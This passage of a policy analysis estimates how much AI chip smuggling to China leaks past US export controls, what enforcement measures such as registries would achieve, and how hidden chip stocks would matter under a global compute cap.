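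Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. A network that sends four shipments a month, each with a 5% chance of being detected, makes 20 on average before investigators notice it. If they then take a year to shut it down, it makes another 48, for a total of 68. Doubling the chance of detection to 10% cuts the total only to 58, while keeping it at 5% and shutting the network down within three months cuts the total to 32.

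The Megaspeed investigation shows how such delays can arise. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export control bureau. The department also waited months to add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. It added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on 23 November 2026. The delay may have done less harm than it seems, because Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case officials had put shipments to the front company on hold long before the indictment.

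### Three ranges for the diverted share

The ranges below are inferences from the evidence above, not published estimates. They give smuggled computing capacity as a share of the capacity produced worldwide over the same period.

**Policing as in 2024 and 2025.** If 2025 output was 12 million H100-equivalents and sales grew 2.5-fold a year, 2024 output was 4.8 million and the two-year total was 16.8 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is 3.9% of that total, and its 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is 1.7 to 9.5%. The diverted share was therefore about 4%, with a range of roughly 2 to 10%.

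The effect of audits, location checks and licences for transit states depends on how much smuggling starts with bulk orders, which a licensing officer can question, rather than small lots. Smugglers will also reroute some of the shipments these measures block.

share stopped = bulk share × bulk stopped + small-lot share × small-lot stopped

share remaining = 1 − share stopped × (1 − share rerouted)

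| Assumption | Low leakage | Middle | High leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling that starts with bulk orders | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Bulk smuggling stopped | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Small-lot smuggling stopped | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Stopped smuggling that finds another route | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Smuggling that remains | 24% | 55% | 85% |

The two largest cases make up about 85% of the discounted tally, but the true bulk share may be lower if small cases are harder to find. Licensing should stop most bulk orders by obscure foreign companies, but the exemption for American buyers leaves a gap. The 50% for rerouting comes from Russia, where other suppliers and routes replaced about half of the lost imports of banned goods. AI chips have far fewer makers, so the middle case uses 25%. The other figures are judgements.

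The middle estimate is 55% of 3.9%, or about 2%. The two low ends multiply to 0.4% and the two high ends to 8%, but that range is too wide. Treating the two errors as independent and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a narrower range of 0.7% to 6%.

The Institute for Progress's figures provide a weak check on this result. They imply about 1 million smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 through 2025 leaves 340,000 for 2026, or about 1% of that year's output if sales again grew 2.5-fold. A lower share is plausible because controls tightened during 2026, but the apparent drop could easily be an artifact of subtracting one group's estimate from another's.

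**Every chip registered from the factory.** CNAS proposed a registry in which owners would report every resale, loss or destruction of an exported chip. Every two weeks officials would pick chips at random, and their owners might have to post them to a nearby American trade office. The deadline would be too short to bring a chip back from China. The number of inspections needed is:

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

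To be 90% sure of noticing 10,000 missing chips out of 1 million registered, officials need 229 inspections. CNAS suggests inspecting about one chip in 2,000 each year. With 10 million chips, that means 5,000 inspections, costing about $12 million a year. The Commerce Department's export control bureau made only about 1,000 end-use checks of all kinds in 2021.

Such a registry would be very effective against bulk smuggling. Suppose a front company buys 40,000 chips a year at a steady pace and sends them all to China. After t years, inspectors will have asked to see an average of 10t² of the missing chips, so the chance that they have asked for none is e^(−10t²). On average, they first ask for a missing chip after about three and a half months, when about 11,000 are gone. If officials need another three months to cut off the company's supply, it gets about 21,000 chips, compared with the 80,000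 that the front company in the Supermicro case allegedly bought.

Random inspections are much less likely to catch small buyers. If a shell company has sent 100 chips to China, there is only about a 5% chance each year that inspectors will ask for one of them. Smugglers would probably respond by splitting their orders. Cocaine traffickers moved away from large shipments in 2024, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026). Enforcement against small lots would therefore have to rely mainly on compulsory location checks on every registered chip.

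If the registry comes on top of the licences, audits and location checks, reasonable assumptions are:

| Assumption | Low leakage | Middle | High leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling that starts with bulk orders | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Bulk smuggling stopped | 98% | 95% | 75% |
| Small-lot smuggling stopped | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Stopped smuggling that finds another route | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Smuggling that remains | 8% | 24% | 63% |

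The same method then gives the last row below.

| Controls | Diverted share, middle | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Policing as in 2024 and 2025 | 4% | 2–10% |
| With audits, location checks and transit-state licences | 2% | 0.7–6% |
| With every chip registered as well | 0.9% | 0.2–3.5% |

The three ranges overlap so much that a diverted share of 3% would fit all of them. The range for the registry applies only to chips made after the registry starts, because millions of unregistered chips are already abroad.

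### Data that would narrow the ranges

Nvidia could publish, or show to a neutral auditor, the serial numbers it found at Megaspeed's sites. That would show whether the case belongs in the tally of smuggled chips. Monthly customs data with a price for each server would show how much of the gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records consists of AI servers. It would also show whether the gap shrank after Malaysia introduced export permits in July 2025.

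Researchers could estimate the detection rate by comparing lists of smuggling networks that prosecutors and journalists compiled separately. Suppose prosecutors know of 30 networks, journalists know of 40, and 12 are on both lists. Journalists have found 12 of the prosecutors' 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of the networks prosecutors missed, their 40 networks are 40% of the total, so the total is 100. The two lists together contain 58 networks, so the detection rate is 58%. In practice, journalists follow up indictments and prosecutors follow up news reports, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Prosecutors would also have to share cases they haven't yet made public, at least with a researcher who has security clearance.

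## Whether partial leakage defeats the purpose

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* points out that the American controls on China are primarily about advanced AI rather than semiconductors. A smuggled chip therefore matters only if it helps its buyer do something the controls are meant to prevent. How much leakage a government can accept depends on its goal, and each goal requires a different measurement.

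| Goal | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Keep a lead in total computing power | The target's total capacity compared with the leader's |
| Delay the target's AI development | Smuggled share of the target's capacity, and how fast that capacity grows |
| Keep chips from the target's military | The number of chips that arrive |
| Cap AI hardware worldwide | The number of undeclared chips compared with the size of a dangerous training run |

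### A lead in total computing power

According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, US-headquartered cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips sold worldwide since 2022. The table compares those 16 million with China's capacity at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling and ChinaTalk's estimates for all other sources.

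| Chinese capacity counted | H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | 2.02 million | 7.9 times |
| Chips in China, without smuggling | 1.36 million | 11.7 times |
| Chips in China and rented abroad | 3.05 million | 5.2 times |
| Chips in China and rented abroad, without smuggling | 2.39 million | 6.7 times |

Smuggling reduces the American lead by about a third if only chips in China count, and by a little over a fifth if rented chips count too. The comparison counts some rented chips for both countries. If American companies own all of them and they count only for China, the lead falls from 5.2 times to 4.9 times.

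Eliminating the lead would take far more smuggling. If every additional smuggled chip came out of the American stock, the two countries would have equal computing capacity once smugglers had moved about 7.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 11 times Epoch AI's median estimate and more than a third of the world's AI computing capacity.

Rhodium Group estimates that the United States could double its lead in 2027, from 6 to 12 times China's capacity, by strictly enforcing controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrawing the licences for H200 sales. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips make up 22% of Chinese capacity in 2026 and rented chips 24%. If those shares hold in 2027, ending smuggling alone would raise the lead from 6 to roughly 7.7 times China's capacity, ending rentals alone would raise it to roughly 7.9, and doing both would raise it to roughly 11.1.

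Later in the decade, China's own production matters more than smuggling. Rhodium Group estimates that even with strict enforcement, the lead in 2030 would range from 5 times, if Chinese chipmakers expand quickly, to 17 times if they don't.

The smuggled stock may be larger than these calculations assume. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The servers in the Supermicro case needed over 100 megawatts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so 1.5 gigawatts could supply up to about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, twice what the Institute for Progress's figures imply for the end of 2026. An extra 1.1 million would cut a sixfold American lead to a little under fivefold.

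Their evidence includes price data that the earlier comparison of Malaysian and Chinese trade records lacked. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, so the gap in the trade records is much harder to explain as ordinary servers. But Nanos and his colleagues sell data on the chip industry, and much of the evidence behind the 1.5-gigawatt figure is private.

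A lead in total capacity also doesn't prevent China from concentrating its chips on one project. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is comparable to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. If a single Chinese company had all the smuggled chips, it could have competed with xAI on hardware. In practice, the chips are spread among many buyers, and ChinaTalk questions how useful they are for large clusters because Nvidia won't service them.

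### How many months the smuggled chips are worth

The value of smuggled chips can also be expressed as time. If a country's computing capacity grows by a constant factor each year, losing part of it sets the country back to an earlier date:

months of delay = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)) ÷ ln(growth factor per year)

According to 정, the Institute for Progress projected before the American rule of November 2026 that Chinese AI companies' capacity would grow about 1.9-fold, from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later.

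| Capacity lost | Share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, low end of Epoch AI's range | 19% | 3.9 months |
| Smuggled chips, Institute for Progress | 22% | 4.6 months |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median | 33% | 7.5 months |
| Smuggled and rented chips, Institute for Progress | 46% | 11.4 months |
| Smuggled chips, high end of Epoch AI's range | 57% | 15.6 months |

Epoch AI's shares include only chips in China, while the Institute's shares and the growth factor also include chips rented abroad. Therefore, 4.6 months is the more consistent estimate for total capacity.

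The formula's most important assumption is that nothing replaces the lost chips. Chinese companies would probably buy more Huawei chips, apply for more H200s or rent more capacity abroad where the rules allow it. If they replaced half the loss, the delay would fall from 7.5 months to 3.4, or from 4.6 to 2.2. The formula also assumes that the remaining capacity keeps growing at the same rate and that every H100-equivalent is equally useful.

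Better enforcement can't remove chips already in China. Suppose smuggling would have supplied 22% of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that the Institute expected Chinese companies to add in 2027. Stopping all of it on 1 January would leave them about two months behind the projection by the end of the year. Ending all rentals would set them back seven months, because the Institute expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and owners can cut off access to chips they have already rented out.

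A country can be years behind in computing capacity but only months behind in AI progress. According to ServerNews, the Institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing capacity for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind the best American ones. At its projected growth rate, China would need more than four years to increase its capacity 16-fold, so its lag in capacity is about eight times as long as its lag in models. If the same ratio applied to smuggled chips, losing 7.5 months of capacity would set Chinese models back by only about one month.

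This last figure is only a rough guide. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation is much cheaper than making the same advances independently, but developers still need chips to serve millions of users or run many experiments at once. A chip shortage may therefore hurt a company trying to take the lead more than one following closely behind.

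People disagree about whether a delay of a few months matters. Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think the United States may have only a limited time to use its lead in computing power. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. If they are right, a delay of a few months would rarely be decisive.

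If the first view is right, even 4.6 months could help a great deal, but only if the United States uses the time. The same limitation applied in the nuclear cases, where delay helped only when something else stopped the programme before it succeeded.

### Chips for the Chinese military

In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen. The records involved 374 companies, including state-owned enterprises, shell companies and other middlemen. The buyers of Nvidia's A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips included operational units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), cyber warfare units and defence institutions already on the US Entity List.

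Many notices named Nvidia products openly and appeared on official military procurement channels. In others, American chips were hidden inside servers described as "domestic". Military buyers also turned increasingly to companies that rent out computing capacity. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military from getting advanced American chips.

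The universities and research institutes that bought at least 56 restricted chips bought them in very small lots. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists one contract for four A100s, which a state-owned institute under the industry ministry wanted for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS flagged the university because it has supplied a design institute owned by a state defence company. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the military would have used the chips.

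Some of these chips may have entered China legally. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, and 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the following year. A military unit could buy one of these 435,000 chips from a Chinese reseller without any smuggling. Of the four models in Costello's records, only the H100 was barred from export to China almost from its release, so purchases of H100s are the best evidence of leakage.

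Many military uses need only a small number of chips. A single server with eight chips can run many open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose the military wanted 5,000 chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025. If enforcement had stopped 98% of them, 5,600 would still have arrived, enough to meet the military's demand if it had first choice. The controls would then create shortages mainly for civilian companies, as the sanctions on Russia probably did when the army could outbid other buyers for scarce parts.

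Training a large model from scratch takes many more chips. CSIS estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000. That is less than a tenth of the number smuggled in 2025, and the Chinese government could ask a company such as Alibaba to train a model on chips it already has. Total denial is therefore unrealistic at any historical leakage rate.

Controls can still make military purchases slower and more expensive, and they force buyers to use middlemen whom investigators can trace. At least eleven Chinese state-linked entities have tried to use restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Renting gives American authorities another source of information, and a cloud provider can check who its customers are and cut them off, whereas Nvidia has no control over a server in a military laboratory. But a military buyer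 can also rent through a front company, and the provider may not look closely at a paying customer.

### Hidden chips under a global cap

Some researchers want states to agree to limit AI training or hardware everywhere, including on their own territory. Under such an agreement, a leak is any stock of chips that a state hides from the others, whether it smuggled them, made them in secret or failed to declare them.

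A hidden stock of chips can be compared with the supercomputers that train the most advanced models. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. If those chips averaged the power of an H100, each supercomputer had about 225,000 to 450,000 H100-equivalents. The table applies three hidden shares to the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The middle share gives a total close to Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled to China.

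| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Cutting-edge supercomputers, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 0.4–0.9 |
| 3% | 600,000 | 1.3–2.7 |
| 7% | 1.4 million | 3.1–6.2 |

Even the smallest of these stocks could train a frontier model, given enough time. A run that took three months on a cutting-edge supercomputer would take three and a half to seven months on 200,000 H100-equivalents, if their owner could link them together. Leakage of 3% leaves the American lead over China largely intact, but under a global cap it could give one state a secret frontier training programme. That programme would have no competition if the other states had stopped their largest runs.

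#### Lower caps and smaller stocks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

These two limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that:

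10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 79 years on one chip

Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. About 290 would need 100 days, and a hidden stock of 200,000 could reach it in three and a half hours. With a cap this low, hiding 1% of the world's chips would be a very large violation.

A breach of the cap isn't necessarily dangerous, however. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times as many calculations as the draft would allow, so a run just above the limit would produce a model weaker than many already in use. Missing 200,000 chips would use up the whole safety margin that the low cap provides. Inspectors who miss 290 have allowed a violation but probably not a catastrophe, and they have a chance to find the site before it grows.

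#### Finding undeclared chips

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and check that the saved copies match the training runs their owners have declared. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain to keep anyone from building up a large untracked stock. Tracking new chips is more practical than tracking those already sold, because few factories can make the most advanced chips.

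The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires states to find existing chips and move them to monitored facilities. A state that suspects another of having a secret site can share intelligence and ask for an inspection. The draft also protects whistleblowers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods that rely on people are especially important for undeclared sites, where nobody will have installed a monitoring device. Much of the technology still needs development and testing.

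A secret data centre is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance each year of reporting it. With 500 people, the chance that nobody reports it in a year is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. With 50 people, it is 78%. A large site also needs a lot of electricity. At the ratio in the Supermicro case, 200,000 H100-equivalents would need over 140 megawatts, and 1.4 million would need about a gigawatt. A state could hide the chips by spreading them over many small sites, but training one model across distant sites is slower and harder.

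Any agreement would also need a reliable starting count. If China joined an agreement and declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, inspectors could not tell from the published estimates whether it had left out another 1.3 million, which would be 6.5% of the world's stock. Nvidia's sales records and serial numbers would help inspectors identify which chips were missing, but not locate them.

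#### How a hidden stock changes over time

Hidden chips wear out, and a state that can't secretly buy more can't easily replace them. At the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS estimates for A100s in heavy use, about 86% would still work after three years. Growth in the world's total stock would also shrink the hidden share. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, a 3% share would fall to 1.2% after one year and 0.5% after two, even without failures.

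A global cap on hardware removes that second effect. If the rest of the world stops adding chips, the hidden stock keeps most of its share. Meanwhile, better algorithms can make the same chips more useful:

effective size after t years = original size × (1 − failure rate)ᵗ × (algorithmic gain per year)ᵗ

Suppose researchers find ways to halve the computation needed for a given result each year, an algorithmic gain of 2.

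| Hidden share at the start | Original size | After three years, no algorithmic progress | After three years, algorithmic gain of 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 171,000 | 1.4 million |
| 3% | 600,000 | 514,000 | 4.1 million |
| 7% | 1.4 million | 1.2 million | 9.6 million |

The last column gives the number of H100s that would have been needed at the start to get the same results. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, a hidden 1% becomes as useful in three years as a hidden 7% was at first. A hidden stock loses value only if algorithms improve by less than about 5% a year, roughly the rate at which chips fail. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to monitor than data centres. Without those restrictions, states would have to keep lowering the cap and find ever smaller hidden stocks.

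### Delayed models at Chinese labs

Supporters of the controls on China point to signs that its AI companies are short of computing power. Z.AI has struggled to develop GLM-5.5, which it planned to release in November 2026, according to Reuters reporting that 정 cites. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing capacity abroad, because Chinese-made chips can't meet its needs. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors.

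A nine-month lag would be two and a half months longer than the Institute for Progress's estimate of the current one. But export controls would not be the only cause, since Ahmed also mentions a crackdown on distillation and the state of Chinese chip technology. A rule that took effect in the month GLM-5.5 was due can't be the only cause of the model's difficulties. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to comply, although some may have cut off Chinese customers early.

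These cases are also mainly about rented chips, so they are weak evidence of what stopping smuggling would achieve. Moonshot may depend on both smuggled chips and chips rented legally abroad. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings suggest that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The filings indicate that the company renting them out distributes drones, and that an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary had sold it the servers. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a leading Chinese lab found smuggled servers worth using even when it could still rent chips legally abroad.

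### Huawei and the Chinese chip industry

Replacing American chips with Chinese ones will be difficult. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, even if it grows in absolute terms.

In a Hudson Institute analysis, Feith cites a similar comparison from the Institute for Progress, which estimates American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's newer chips. It puts Huawei's production at 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1 to 2% of the American total. Feith also writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

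Critics reply that the controls are helping to create a competitor. Analysts expect Chinese-made AI chips to supply 90% of China's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. ServerNews reports that Huawei says its Ascend 960DT AI training chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.

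The 90% figure doesn't show that the industry can meet demand. If China imported no chips, its own manufacturers would have 100% of the market even if they made very few. The premium on smuggled chips better indicates how well Chinese chips meet buyers' needs. Companies that pay 50 to 100% above the manufacturer's price for a server without a warranty evidently don't think the Chinese alternative is good enough.

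It's also unclear how much of the industry's growth the controls have caused. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission, reported that by April 2026 China had bought none of the chips that the United States had recently allowed. The Chinese government apparently favoured domestic manufacturers even if this caused shortages. By November about 40,000 H200s had arrived, less than 1% of the capacity of Chinese AI companies. China would probably have supported Huawei even without American controls, but the controls gave it a stronger reason and gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia.

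Every smuggled Nvidia chip is potentially a lost sale for Huawei, so successful enforcement would give Chinese manufacturers more customers. This may matter little for the next few years, since they already struggle to expand production. If the shortage of memory chips ended, the extra demand could help them much more.

### Strong models with fewer chips

Chinese labs have released strong open-weight models despite the controls. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that these labs have narrowed the performance gap with the leading Western models and charge far less. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which makes them the largest family there. Wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users.

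The shortage of chips may have encouraged some of this. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines have pushed Chinese developers to focus on different aspects of AI development and find their own innovations. Chan argues in written testimony to a House committee that China is running several AI races, and that it is more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in the physical world than on reaching human-level AI first. If Chan is right, a lead in computing power may not give the United States an advantage in the areas China cares about most.

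Distillation is one reply to this argument. CNAS (2026) warns that each new generation of American models gives Chinese developers another chance to lock in gains by copying from it. To the extent that Chinese models depend on distillation, their quality is weak evidence of how well Chinese labs would do on their own. But distillation also means that chip controls alone can't preserve an American lead, since it doesn't require smuggled chips.

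When a Chinese lab publishes a method that halves the cost of training, an American company with several times as many chips can use it too. The controls may therefore have encouraged useful research without reducing the American lead. This reasoning doesn't extend to which models customers use, because a company that has built its products on a Chinese model such as Qwen may be reluctant to switch to an American one.

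Chinese models can also spread abroad without many chips in China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that these models also run on American chips and cloud services. A customer in Germany can download a Chinese model and run it on legally bought Nvidia chips. Hardware controls limit how many new models Chinese labs can train and how many users the labs can serve themselves, but have little effect on models that are already public.

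### Lost sales and leverage

China bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Huang and others argue that giving up this market pushes China towards self-sufficiency and wastes an opportunity to keep it dependent on American chips.

The November 2026 rule adds to the cost. The Carnegie Endowment reports that large American cloud companies have been investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that much of the region's capacity was meant for Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years. In a deal outside those countries, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese provider, about 50 times the computing capacity that a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. 정 reports that the Emirati company DAMAC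 cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

Supporters reply that the same sales would strengthen China's AI companies, which absorb foreign technology better than Soviet industry did. They also doubt that dependence on American chips gives the United States much leverage, since China accepted shortages in 2026 rather than buy chips it was allowed to have. Access to rented chips is easier to withdraw. Before the new rule, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the United States might have left cloud access open on purpose, to keep market share, monitor Chinese companies and retain the threat of cutting them off. The government has now carried out part of that threat, but does not yet know whether Chinese companies will make concessions or turn to Huawei.

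Smuggling complicates the argument about lost sales because Nvidia usually gets paid for smuggled chips too. In the Supermicro case, the front company allegedly paid ordinary prices, and the mark-up went to the middlemen. The United States kept most of the revenue but lost the ability to set conditions on who used the chips or to cut them off later. Rhodium Group therefore considers action against smuggling and unregulated rentals a prerequisite both for selling to China on American terms and for refusing to sell at all.
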